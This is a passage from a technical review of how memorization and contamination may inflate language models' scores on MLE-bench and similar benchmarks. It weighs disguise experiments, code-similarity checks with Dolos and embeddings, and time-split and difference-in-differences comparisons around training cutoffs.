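| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| **Average, memorized** | **89.2%** | **85.2%** | **82.8%** | **74.4%** |
| ACS Income | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
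| Intensive care | 69% | 71% | 71% | 55% |
| FICO (credit) | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% |
| ACS Travel | 62% | 62% | 65% | 48% |
| **Average, novel** | **69.0%** | **69.5%** | **70.3%** | **54.8%** |

The table omits a fifth novel dataset, Spaceship Titanic, which is synthetic and describes a fictional event. "Novel" means the researchers' tests found no memorized rows. The GPT-4 version in this experiment had training data up to December 2023, so it may have been trained on some of the novel datasets without memorizing them.

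Average accuracy fell by 6.4 points from the original format to the task format on the memorized datasets, and rose by 1.3 points on the novel ones. Information lost in the rewriting is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same changes did not lower average accuracy on the novel datasets. Titanic alone accounts for half of the average drop. GPT-4 lost only one or two points on Adult and Diabetes, even though it could recite the opening rows of both, so memorizing a dataset did not always raise accuracy much.

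The inflation was still large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether GPT-4 beats logistic regression, a standard statistical method. GPT-4 beat it on three of the five memorized datasets in the original format, but on only one in the task format, by a margin within the standard error. GPT-4 never beat it on the novel datasets in the original format.

On the novel datasets, however, GPT-4 scored about 14 points lower in the statistical format, even though it had not memorized any of their rows. The score fell because the model could no longer apply what it knew about the world. For example, it could not use the fact that people with more education tend to earn more when the education column was called X3.

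### Programming problems that people could not read

In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of disguise, damaging the text of the problems themselves. They used 20 old problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, 20 LeetCode problems published in March 2025, and 20 from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems released in 2021. They added typing errors, deleted random words or cut off the end of each text, at ten levels of severity up to 1.0. They then tested five models on the damaged problems, all released before the newest problems were published. One was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that Chan and colleagues tested.

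At a damage level of 0.3, performance fell by 5% on the old LeetCode problems and by 49% on the new ones. At levels above 0.7, the models solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and the new ones in none of 900. Four researchers with strong coding skills looked at samples of the damaged text and judged that they could not solve any of the programming problems above a level of 0.5. In one case, all the models solved an old problem from the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ", which omits the instruction to reverse the integer's digits.

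Even without damage, the new problems were harder for the models, with an average success rate of about 33%, compared with 61% on the old ones. This extra difficulty cannot explain the whole difference. If damage had reduced success by the same proportion on both sets, the models would have solved about 65 of the 900 heavily damaged new problems.

Sendyka and colleagues also tested whether the models were just good at repairing damaged text. They wrote a new problem that resembled a famous one about finding the median of two sorted arrays, but asked which array was longer. All five models solved the clean version. When the researchers damaged the text, three models answered the famous problem instead, and none identified the real question. Repairing the text would have recovered the real question, so the models seem to have been matching what was left of the text to a problem they had memorized.

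The old problems were the first 20 in a widely copied dataset, and are probably among the most repeated programming exercises on the internet. A typical Kaggle competition appears online less often. Sendyka and colleagues also say that, with only three sets of problems, they cannot rule out other differences between the sets. But the study raises a direct concern about the MLE-bench experiment, because if a model can identify a very familiar problem from a broken sentence, removing the title and sponsor will not stop the model from recognizing it.

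Chan and colleagues interpret an unchanged score on disguised competitions in the usual way, as a sign that the model does not depend on memory, while Sendyka and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model does. Each interpretation makes sense for its own kind of disguise. A capable model should do equally well with or without memory when the rewritten text still contains everything needed to solve the problem, but only memory can supply necessary information that the rewrite removed. MLE-bench's rewritten descriptions keep that information, so the unchanged score there could come from either a model with no useful memories or one that recognized every competition.

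### What a heavier disguise takes away

A more thorough rewrite of the Kaggle descriptions would make the competitions harder to recognize, but it would also remove information that a good engineer would legitimately use. In the competition on atoms, someone could rename every file and column and describe the task as predicting a number from labeled points in space. GPT-4o would probably not recognize the competition, but it also could not identify the points as atoms, so it could not use the typical lengths of bonds between carbon and hydrogen or the effect of those bonds on the answer. Its score could drop because it no longer recalled the winning solution or because it could no longer apply chemistry, and nobody could tell which from the score alone.

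In general terms:

*measured drop = inflation that the disguise removes + loss of legitimate information − any gain from clearer wording*

Other experiments have the same ambiguity. *LLM-ACES* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes equations to fit data from physical and biological systems. The fit became nearly perfect within a few rounds when the model saw the real names of systems and variables, but stopped improving at an error of about 10⁻⁴ when generic labels replaced them. The researchers used the labels to distinguish recalled equations from discovered ones, but a physicist who is told that some measurements come from a pendulum will also find the equation faster, without having seen those measurements before.

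*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that models classified table rows much less accurately without column names and task descriptions, and attributes the drop to the models being less able to use background knowledge. One of its two main examples was the Diabetes dataset, and Bordt and colleagues had found that GPT-4 had memorized that dataset. Qiu and colleagues recognized the risk of memorization and extended the comparison to six newer datasets.

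*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that disguise can lower accuracy even when there is no memorization to remove. GPT-4o mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls and the later ratings all came after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. Its estimates were still more accurate with the real transcripts than with versions that replaced names and numbers with placeholders. The paper gives the example of a company laying off 10,000 workers, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements read the same once the name and number are hidden.

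Earlier finance researchers had treated the gap between real and disguised text as an upper bound on the effect of memory. Wu and colleagues argue that the gap does not measure memory, because much or all of it can come from information the disguise removes. The upper bound also holds only if the disguise blocks recognition completely and does not otherwise help the model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that placeholders may improve answers to questions designed to trigger popular misconceptions, because the names that prompt those mistakes are gone. It also suggests that more capable models may depend more on specific names. If so, a disguise that lowered GPT-4o's score only slightly could lower a 2026 model's score more, even if neither model had memorized any solutions.

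### Disguising new competitions as well

Researchers can separate the two readings by applying the same disguise to tasks that the model cannot have memorized. Any drop on those tasks must come from lost information or changed wording. Subtracting it from the drop on the older tasks leaves an estimate of the effect of memory:

*effect of memory ≈ drop on old tasks − drop on new tasks*

For GPT-4 in Bordt and colleagues' task format, this gives 6.4 − (−1.3), or 7.7 points. In the statistical format it gives 14.8 − 14.2, or 0.6 points, even though the memorized rows helped just as much in the original format. The subtraction assumes that both groups lose the same amount of legitimate information, and here they probably did not. Iris and Wine are easy to classify from the numbers alone, so removing the column names took away little useful information. The assumption mattered less in the task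 format, a lighter disguise, because the loss on the novel datasets was close to zero.

This favors an intermediate disguise for Kaggle competitions, one that removes identifying details but keeps the subject. In the example on atoms, `mulliken_charges.csv` could become `atomic_charges.csv`, and the sample rows could start from 1. The data files would have to change too, since an agent also reads those. One model is *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, which disguised a published healthcare dataset by renaming every column, attributing the data to a fictional Australian health network, keeping a random 85% of the rows and adding slight noise to the costs.

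The extra comparison makes the final estimate less precise. If researchers measured the drop on new competitions as precisely as Chan and colleagues measured it on the original 75, the standard error would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6 points. The 95% interval would then extend 3.2 points in each direction, which is more than a third of GPT-4o's medal rate. More seeds would narrow the interval but would not reduce the uncertainty from having few new competitions to disguise.

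## Do winning submissions resemble public solutions?

An agent that has memorized a public solution might reproduce parts of it in its own code. Chan and colleagues (2024) and Brilliantov and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlap using the same comparison program, and neither group found a copied solution. These results make wholesale copying unlikely, but they provide little evidence on whether agents recall ideas from public solutions and implement them in new code.

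### How Dolos compares two programs

The program, Dolos, helps teachers find copied code in students' assignments. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, explain that it first parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. It then masks the names of variables and functions, the contents of text strings, and the comments, so renaming every variable in a copied program does not change what Dolos compares.

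Dolos writes out the tree as a sequence of tokens, which here are elements of code rather than the word pieces a language model processes. It converts every run of *k* consecutive tokens into a number called a fingerprint. Chan and colleagues used the default setting, *k* = 23. The runs overlap, so a passage of 100 tokens contains 78 of them. Changing one token in the middle alters the 23 runs that include it and leaves the other 55 intact. To remove every match, a copier would have to make a structural change at least once every 23 tokens.

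To save memory, Dolos keeps only about one fingerprint from each window of neighboring fingerprints, always the one with the lowest value. Maertens and colleagues note that two files that share a passage will therefore usually keep the same fingerprints for it, and moving blocks of code around does not hide the match. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes Dolos as more robust to complex changes because it uses the code's structure as well as its tokens.

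The similarity of two files is the share of their fingerprints that they have in common:

*similarity = fingerprints found in both files / fingerprints found in either file*

A high score does not prove copying. Dolos points out suspicious pairs, and a person has to examine them.

### Medal-winning submissions and the top notebooks

MLE-bench compares an agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition. If an attempt's similarity to any notebook exceeds 60%, the rules disqualify it and call for further review. Chan and colleagues ran this check on all medal-winning submissions and found no plagiarism. They also plotted the highest similarity score for each medal-winning submission by GPT-4o and o1-preview in the AIDE harness, and none was above 60%.

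Judging by the medal rates and numbers of seeds, the plot covers about 440 submissions, 235 by GPT-4o and 203 by o1-preview. If 1% of such submissions were close copies of a top notebook, and copies occurred independently, a sample of 440 would contain at least one about 99% of the time. These two models therefore rarely copied those notebooks closely.

The similarity score can miss partial copying because it depends heavily on file length. Suppose a notebook has 1,500 fingerprints, many of them from charts and data exploration, and an agent's script has 300. If 240 of the script's fingerprints came from the notebook, the files would share 240 of 1,560 distinct fingerprints, a similarity of only 15%. Copying the entire script would raise the score to just 20%. A script can reach 60% only if it has at least 60% as many fingerprints as the notebook.

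The comparison also leaves out public code outside the top 50 notebooks, such as a winner's GitHub repository. Masking text strings makes Dolos harder to fool, but it also hides the names of pretrained networks, which programmers often write as strings to load them. The name of the network that won a competition is one of the more useful things an agent could recall.

The benchmark's instructions also warn agents that plagiarized submissions will be disqualified. This warning could lead a model that has memorized a notebook to rewrite the code but keep the method.

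### Blocked outputs from Gemini 1.5 Pro

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, never reached this check. Chan and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried to evaluate it, but the service repeatedly blocked its outputs because it had flagged them "for recitation". The flags suggest that the model was producing text close to something that already existed, which may mean it had memorized the material. The flags came up while the team was trying to run the benchmark itself, unlike the recall of Titanic rows by GPT-4's base model.

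The hint is weak, however, because the footnote does not identify the matching text, the competitions involved or the share of outputs affected. The model could have been repeating a winning notebook, an example from a software library's documentation or the standard opening lines of many Kaggle scripts. The last two are not specific to a competition, so repeating them would not inflate the score. The filter may also have been wrong.

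The finding of no plagiarism applies only to models whose outputs were not blocked, because a model that showed signs of recitation dropped out of the experiment. Later Gemini models have completed MLE-bench tasks. In *MLE-STAR*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a valid submission in every attempt at the benchmark's 22 low-complexity competitions.

### Agents' code and winners' posts

*MLE-STAR* compared its agent's code with forum discussions instead of notebooks. It paired each of 25 top discussion posts from 7 competitions with the agent's final solutions, generated with Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a total of 75 pairs. It then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each solution "just copy and pastes the reference discussion", with "Novel" and "Same" as the only permitted labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled all 75 pairs "Novel".

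This is weak evidence against memorization. A forum post is mostly prose, so a program could follow its plan exactly without being a copy of it. The team reports no test of whether the judge would ever answer "Same", such as checking that it recognizes programs deliberately written from the posts.

The sample is also small. With three runs per competition, the 75 pairs contain only 21 different solutions. Even if the judge made no mistakes, finding no copies among 21 solutions would be compatible with a copying rate as high as 13%.

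### A larger comparison based on containment

Brilliantov and colleagues ran a much larger check on Malena, their minimal harness. They collected 1,350 public solutions to the 30 competitions in their study, an average of 45 per competition, and compared each one with every piece of code in their sample from Malena. This produced 924,750 pairs, which implies a sample of 685 pieces of code.

They used Dolos but replaced its similarity score because of the problem with file length. Malena's files are usually much shorter than Kaggle notebooks, so the standard score would stay low even if the agent had copied a fragment word for word. Their alternative is containment:

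*containment = tokens of the smaller file that also appear in the larger file / all tokens of the smaller file*

In the earlier example, where the agent copied 240 of its script's 300 fingerprints, the same calculation on fingerprints gives 80% instead of 15%.

For a baseline, the researchers calculated containment for 473,850 pairs of human solutions, which they describe as independently written. They flagged a pair of agent and human code only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the human pairs on two measures, containment and the length of the longest matching run. No pair met both conditions. The percentiles for containment were:

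| Pairs compared | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human solutions | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Malena and a human solution | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

In 99% of pairs, the two files shared no more than 2% of the smaller file's tokens. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that this is the level of overlap to expect from independently written code.

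Their conclusion is sound for large-scale copying, since an agent that pasted in most of a public solution from this collection would have exceeded both thresholds. Copying a smaller amount could go undetected. If 400 of the 4,000 tokens in an agent's file came from a winner's feature-engineering function, containment would be 0.10, which is below the 0.143 threshold, even though that function might be the reason the submission won a medal.

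### What the human baseline measures

The comparison with human pairs is less demanding than it appears, because many Kaggle entrants start by duplicating a public notebook and editing it. About 4,700 of the human pairs have a containment above 0.453, meaning that the two files share more than 45% of the smaller one's tokens. That much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the top of the human distribution probably reflects copying between people. An agent could copy a fair amount and still have lower containment than those pairs.

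Most of the pairs also come from different competitions, since the researchers compared every agent file with every human solution. A program for finding tumors is unlikely to resemble one for predicting taxi fares, even if the model has memorized public solutions. The separate embedding check, described below, used only the 62,207 pairs from the same competition. If it used the same files, only 6.7% of the pairs in the code check could have shown that the agent had memorized a solution to the competition it was attempting.

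The percentiles could therefore hide some overlap. The top 1% of the agent–human pairs is about 9,250 pairs. If these were all same-competition pairs, about 15% of same-competition pairs would have a containment above 0.020, and the table would be the same. This problem does not affect the finding that no pairs were flagged, because the researchers tested each pair individually. Pooling the competitions probably made that test stricter, since unrelated human solutions lower the threshold.

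Differences in style also complicate the comparison. Most pairs in both groups are unrelated, so memory of a particular solution cannot explain why the agent's median containment is a quarter of the human median. A likelier reason is that Kaggle notebooks share common code, such as blocks for loading data and drawing charts, while Malena writes short scripts in its own style. The low overlap would then partly reflect differences in how agents and people format their work.

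A better baseline would hold the agent's style constant. Researchers could compare Malena's code with human solutions to the same competition and to other competitions of the same type. Extra overlap within the same competition would suggest either memorization or the demands of the task. Code from a model trained before the competition could help separate the two, because that model would attempt the same task without having trained on its solutions.

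### Similarity of meaning

Brilliantov and colleagues repeated the comparison with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that similar pieces get similar lists. They split each solution into overlapping chunks, embedded each chunk with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and compared only solutions to the same competition. This gave them 62,207 agent-human pairs and 33,465 human-human pairs.

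The mean cosine measure compares the average embeddings of the two solutions. Chamfer similarity matches each chunk of one solution to the closest chunk of the other, does the same in reverse, and averages the results.

| Measure | Pairs compared | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Two human solutions | 0.735 | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
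| Mean cosine | Malena and a human solution | 0.773 | 0.880 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Chamfer | Two human solutions | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
| Chamfer | Malena and a human solution | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.746 |

The researchers also subtracted a background level of 0.504, the median Chamfer similarity of 5,000 random pairs of agent and human code from different competitions. This lowers every Chamfer value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the comparison.

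The paper emphasizes the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity, where copied solutions should appear. The agent's values there are lower than the human ones, though here too copying between entrants probably raises the human values. At the median, the agent's code resembles human solutions slightly more than they resemble one another. Either knowledge of the usual methods for such problems or memory of the popular approach to each competition would produce this result.

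Averaging also hides short copied passages. Suppose two solutions have 20 chunks each, and every chunk's best match has a similarity of 0.638, the agent's median. If the agent had copied one chunk exactly, that chunk's similarity would be 1, but the Chamfer score would rise only to 0.656, still below the 0.741 that a tenth of the human pairs exceed.

### Would a memorized solution work the first time?

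Brilliantov and colleagues also offer an argument that does not depend on comparing code. If Malena's solutions came mostly from memory, they reason, a model should score nearly as well when it writes a complete program without feedback, because recalling an answer does not require any.

The researchers tested two ways of working, each with a six-hour limit. In the chat version, the model received the task description and a summary of the data, and had to reply with a complete script. If the script failed, the model received the error message and was asked to correct the script, so this was not strictly a single attempt. In the agent version, the model could open the files, run code and test its ideas before the main training run. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the strongest models in the study, did far better as agents. They call this result "the opposite of what contamination would predict".

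The result does rule out the extreme possibility that the model stores finished programs that win medals as they are. Partial memories are more plausible, but the remembered code would still need a lot of work. A notebook from 2019 may call functions that current libraries have removed, or expect different file locations or more graphics memory than the machine has. MLE-bench has also changed most of the test sets, so row counts and settings tuned to the original data may no longer fit. Unlike a model restricted to chat, which has to guess, an agent that remembers the right approach can fix these problems by running the code.

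Memory could therefore be worth more to an agent than to a chat model. In the following invented example, memory raises both medal rates:

| | Chat version | Agent version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory of the competitions | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| With memory of the competitions | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The agent's score is inflated by 15 points, yet the gap between the versions is larger with memory than without it. A large gap therefore does not rule out substantial inflation.

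The study's results for the DeepSeek V4 models support the same point. The preview releases scored about the same in both versions, while the final releases did clearly better as agents. The memorization argument implies that the preview models were the ones relying on stored answers, but Brilliantov and colleagues say the two sets of releases had comparable base models and suggest that the final ones did better because they had more training in using tools. If so, the gap reflects skill with tools and is a poor measure of memory.

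The gap would be more informative if researchers compared it across competitions. They could score the chat version on competitions that were probably in a model's training data and on similar ones too recent to be included. An unusually high chat score on the older competitions would suggest recall.

### The same idea in different code

Brilliantov and colleagues also describe two runs that show why code comparisons miss recalled strategies. In a competition on grading eye disease from photographs, Malena used pseudo-labeling in one run with GLM 5.2 and another with Kimi K3. In this technique, the agent trains a set of models, has them label the test images, and trains again with those images included. Only about one in ten runs on this competition used it, and none of the runs with the other methods examined did.

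The two versions had the same core but different code around it. With GLM 5.2, the agent gave the new images a fifth of the weight of the original ones, repeated the process over several rounds, and searched through up to 324 combinations of models. With Kimi K3, it started from models it had already trained and controlled the influence of the new images by repeating them in the training data. Two such programs could share few 23-token sequences, even though a reader would immediately recognize the common idea.

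The researchers describe pseudo-labeling as independently rediscovered, but elsewhere they list it among techniques "borrowed from the Kaggle community". Both descriptions could be accurate, because neither run had access to the other and both models' training data probably covered the technique. Knowing the technique is general expertise. Using it would count as score inflation only if the model had memorized that it worked in this particular competition and used it for that reason, and the finished code would be the same either way.

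In a competition on identifying individual whales, Malena settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 saved versions of its code. One stage learned to represent each whale's tail as a list of numbers, and the other looked up the most similar known whales. In the remaining 63 versions, Malena kept that design and improved its parts, for example with larger images and different networks. The log would contain the same long series of experiments whether Malena worked out the design or remembered it.

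Detecting recalled strategies would require comparing methods instead of code. Brilliantov and colleagues have already developed much of the necessary method. For 10 competitions, they had a language model describe each technique in the agents' code without task-specific details, then grouped descriptions of the same technique. Researchers could process the winners' posts in the same way and count how often agents choose a winner's unusual techniques. A high count alone would not be evidence of recall, because a good engineer might choose the same techniques. It would be evidence if models that had seen the posts chose them more often than equally capable models trained before the posts existed.

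## What a comparison around the training cutoff can show

A model cannot have memorized the solutions to a competition that began after its training data ended, so in principle memorization does not inflate an agent's score on such tasks. A time-split comparison subtracts that score from the agent's score on older tasks and treats the difference as an estimate of inflation. However, the difference also includes any gap in difficulty between the older and newer tasks.

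### The simple difference

The simplest version uses one model and its training cutoff:

*measured difference = average score on tasks before the cutoff − average score on tasks after it*

Call the score an agent would get with no memory of a task its unseen score. If the model has no memory of the newer tasks, the measured difference has two parts:

*measured difference = inflation on older tasks + (unseen score on older tasks − unseen score on newer tasks)*

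The part in parentheses is zero only if the older and newer tasks are equally hard for the agent. Suppose an agent wins medals on 50% of older competitions and 40% of newer ones. If it would have won medals on 45% of the older ones without memorization, then 5 points of the 10-point gap are inflation, and the other 5 come from the newer competitions being harder.

Researchers often attribute the whole difference between scores before and after the cutoff to contamination. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) does so for forecasting questions, where models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their cutoffs. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 55.6% of 27 earlier questions correctly and 39.8% of 181 later ones. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 36 points, even before accounting for any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

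Comparing tasks of similar difficulty helps, but it divides a small sample into smaller ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, splits 40 tasks into three difficulty levels and two periods, which leaves fewer than seven tasks per group on average. An agent using o4-mini scored 22.5 points higher on older easy tasks than on newer easy ones, but 7.9 points lower on older hard tasks than on newer hard ones.

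A model may find newer tasks harder than older ones of the same general difficulty, even if it has memorized neither. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, a pattern that auditors usually interpret as contamination. The researchers attribute it to models legitimately knowing more about events close to their cutoff, and to this knowledge going out of date. Machine learning tasks depend less on current events, but a model may still know the software libraries and methods of its own period better than later ones.

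Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone cannot determine inflation, however many questions researchers add. If an agent scores 60% on both older and newer tasks, its inflation could be zero, or it could be 20 points if the agent would have scored only 40% on the older tasks without memorization. Because the observed scores are the same in both cases, equal scores are evidence of no inflation only if researchers have some other reason to think the older and newer tasks are comparable.

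### Two models with different cutoffs

A second model can supply some of the missing information. Suppose one model's training data ends in early 2024 and another's ends in early 2025. Only the later model could have memorized tasks from the year between, and neither could have memorized tasks from after both cutoffs. If the newer tasks are harder, both models should do worse on them. Any extra fall in the later model's score suggests that memory was helping it on the tasks from the year between:

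*effect of memory ≈ (later model's score between the cutoffs − its score after both) − (earlier model's score between the cutoffs − its score after both)*

Statisticians call this design difference-in-differences. The following example is invented:

| | Tasks between the cutoffs | Tasks after both cutoffs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the later cutoff | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| Model with the earlier cutoff | 40% | 34% | 6 points |

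The simple difference for the later model is 14 points. The earlier model's score fell by 6 points even though it had no memory of the tasks, so the estimated effect of memory is 14 − 6, or 8 points.

Now suppose each group holds 12 tasks, and each task's score is a medal rate over many seeds. Let the scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, and let the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7, because both tend to fail the hard tasks. The gap between the models on a single task then has a standard deviation of 40 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)), or about 31 points. The standard error of the estimate is:

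√(31²/12 + 31²/12) ≈ 13 points

The 95% interval for the 8-point effect runs from about −17 to 33 points, so the result is consistent with either a large effect or none. A common rule, which Zhang and Stadie use, puts the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at 2.8 times the standard error, which is about 35 points here. Detecting an effect of 8 points would take about 235 tasks in each period, and running more seeds would not help much.

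Adding the second model can make the estimate less noisy. Under the same assumptions, the simple difference for the later model alone has a standard error of 16 points. Comparing the models task by task cancels much of the variation in difficulty, which outweighs the noise the second model adds as long as the correlation is above 0.5.

### Choosing the second model

The design assumes that, without memory, both models' scores would change by the same amount from one period to the next, even if the models differ in ability. This is a weaker assumption than equal task difficulty across periods, but it fails when one model is very weak. That model scores near zero in both periods, so its score cannot fall much when the tasks get harder, and the comparison attributes almost all of the stronger model's fall to memory.

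Zhang and Stadie demonstrate this with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They scored forecasts by how much lower their squared error was than a crowd's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose GPT-5 as the comparison model in advance because its scores changed over time in a similar way to Qwen's, and they found no significant effect of memory. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated effect rose to 0.055.

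Exposed and unexposed models of similar ability are hard to find because newer models tend to be both more capable and exposed to more benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked at 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and every model could have seen the test questions for nine of the benchmarks. Adding older models from a collection of 69 did not help, because the few unexposed ones were too weak to compare with the others. On one mathematics benchmark, the estimated effect of exposure changed from positive to negative depending on how the researchers weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

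*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Across companies, the cutoff is almost inseparable from the model, because each model has only one cutoff. The study therefore focused on two models whose cutoffs fell within its 2024 sample, and used five others, whose exposure did not change during the year, to measure any general change over time. Another option is to compare two versions of a model from the same developer, though the newer version usually has better training as well as a later cutoff.

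Researchers can check a result by repeating the calculation at other dates. If memory is responsible, a model's advantage should drop at its own cutoff and not at another model's. Zhang and Stadie found this pattern on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming contest problems. Compared with models whose cutoffs were in 2025, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other five dates. The comparison models could have seen problems from both before and after these dates, but this version of the test only requires that their exposure not change suddenly there, and it did not. The study used 1,055 problems, about 14 times the number of tasks in MLE-bench.

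A drop in score at the training cutoff is good evidence of memorization, but the size of the drop may not equal the inflation. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. The first copy's score dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, but training on the outcomes had raised its score on the earlier questions by an average of only 0.024. One reason for the difference is that 83% of the stated outcomes were "no", so the copy learned to favor "no", which hurt its forecasts on later questions and made the drop larger. A similar overestimate could occur if a model applied an old competition's winning approach to a new competition where it did not fit.

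### Why cutoffs are blurred

The calculations so far assume that a model has seen everything before its cutoff and nothing after it. Outsiders depend on the cutoff date the developer reports, which may be precise only to the month or year, and some developers publish no date. For models without a published date, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of contamination in bug-fixing benchmarks, assumes a cutoff three months before release.

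Later stages of training can also add material from after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues, whose Codeforces study used September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-4, note in a footnote that the model's training included a small amount of later data. The cutoff is also blurry for events just before it, because people keep writing about an event long after it ends. A competition that closed a month before the cutoff may have few public write-ups in the training data, so the model would have had little chance to memorize its solutions.

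If the older and newer tasks are equally hard, the effect of blurring is easy to calculate:

*measured difference = gain per task seen × (share of older tasks seen − share of newer tasks seen)*

Suppose memory adds 10 points on every task whose solutions the model has seen, and the model has seen solutions to 90% of the older tasks and 15% of the newer ones. Average scores are then inflated by 9 points on the older tasks and 1.5 on the newer ones, so the measured difference is only 7.5 points. A blurred cutoff therefore tends to make the comparison understate inflation. Leaving out tasks from a few months on either side of the cutoff reduces the problem but shrinks the sample.

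### New repositories with old code

An accurate cutoff does not guarantee that a newer task is new to the model, because people reuse old material. BenchChecker provides some evidence of how often this happens in code. It looks for snippets that recur within a repository and picks a word in each that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It then gives the model the code before that word and records whether the model can supply it. BenchChecker uses the number of successes to calculate a p-value, the probability that the model would do at least that well if the repository had not been in its training data.

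Wu and colleagues applied the tool to 580 repositories from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. Their owners had created them between October and December 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models tested, apart from what the paper describes as minimal overlap. The tool still flagged many of them at p below 0.05:

| Model | Repositories flagged | Share of 580 | Flagged beyond the 29 expected by chance |
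|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 78 | 13% | 49 |
| DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite | 82 | 14% | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 12% | 39 |

Chance alone would produce about 29 flags if 5% of unseen repositories fell below the threshold. The additional 39 to 53 flags suggest that each model's training data included material from perhaps 7% to 9% of the repositories.

The figure of 29 is a rough estimate of the number of chance flags. The true number could be lower because the p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. Between 278 and 292 repositories had a p-value of exactly 1, which happens when the model supplies none of the words. The true number could also be higher, because the calculation treats snippets from one repository as independent when they often share code, and because it relies on an estimate of how often models guess correctly.

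Reused code probably explains many of the flags. All three models triggered a flag on a repository that collects Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. In a separate validation with models whose training data is public, reused code accounted for 90.3% of BenchChecker's false flags on repositories too new to be in the data.

Wu and colleagues also report that models produced exact line completions up to 60% more often in flagged repositories than in the others. That difference does not measure score inflation, because widely copied code may be easier to complete even for a model that never saw the particular repository. The equivalent problem arises on Kaggle when a new competition resembles an earlier one so closely that an old winning solution works again, as happened with the olympiad mathematics competitions.

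### Questions written from dated papers

A time-split comparison can also miss contamination because of how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of questions written from the same papers and found different patterns around the cutoff.

The researchers started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. The model o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that each had one definite answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 then filtered out trivial and duplicate questions. The researchers removed another 47 by hand, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

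Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after each model's cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78), whereas it should have fallen if memory of the papers had helped. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations, although all the models answered the same questions. The researchers call the rise puzzling and suggest that more of the recent papers may contain trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If so, the change in difficulty could have hidden some inflation.

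For the second kind of question, o4-mini blanked out five meaningful terms in a paper's abstract, and the tested model had to fill them in. On 400 of the same papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These falls are small, since sampling error alone would be about 2.2 points with 2,000 blanks divided evenly between the two periods. Three other models had larger falls, from 3.5 to 5.3 points, on a separate set of mathematics papers.

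The team then rewrote existing questions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on original LiveCodeBench problems from after their training cutoffs. This drop was no longer clear when o4-mini changed the problems' names, settings and example values but kept the same algorithm. Rewriting reduced the drop less on multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank only from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

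### What the influence functions added

Falling or steady accuracy cannot show whether a model trained on a particular paper. Zhang and colleagues therefore used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. They wrote one question of each kind per paper and used influence functions to estimate which training documents had most affected the model's answers. An influence function approximates how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. This avoids retraining the model with each document removed in turn.

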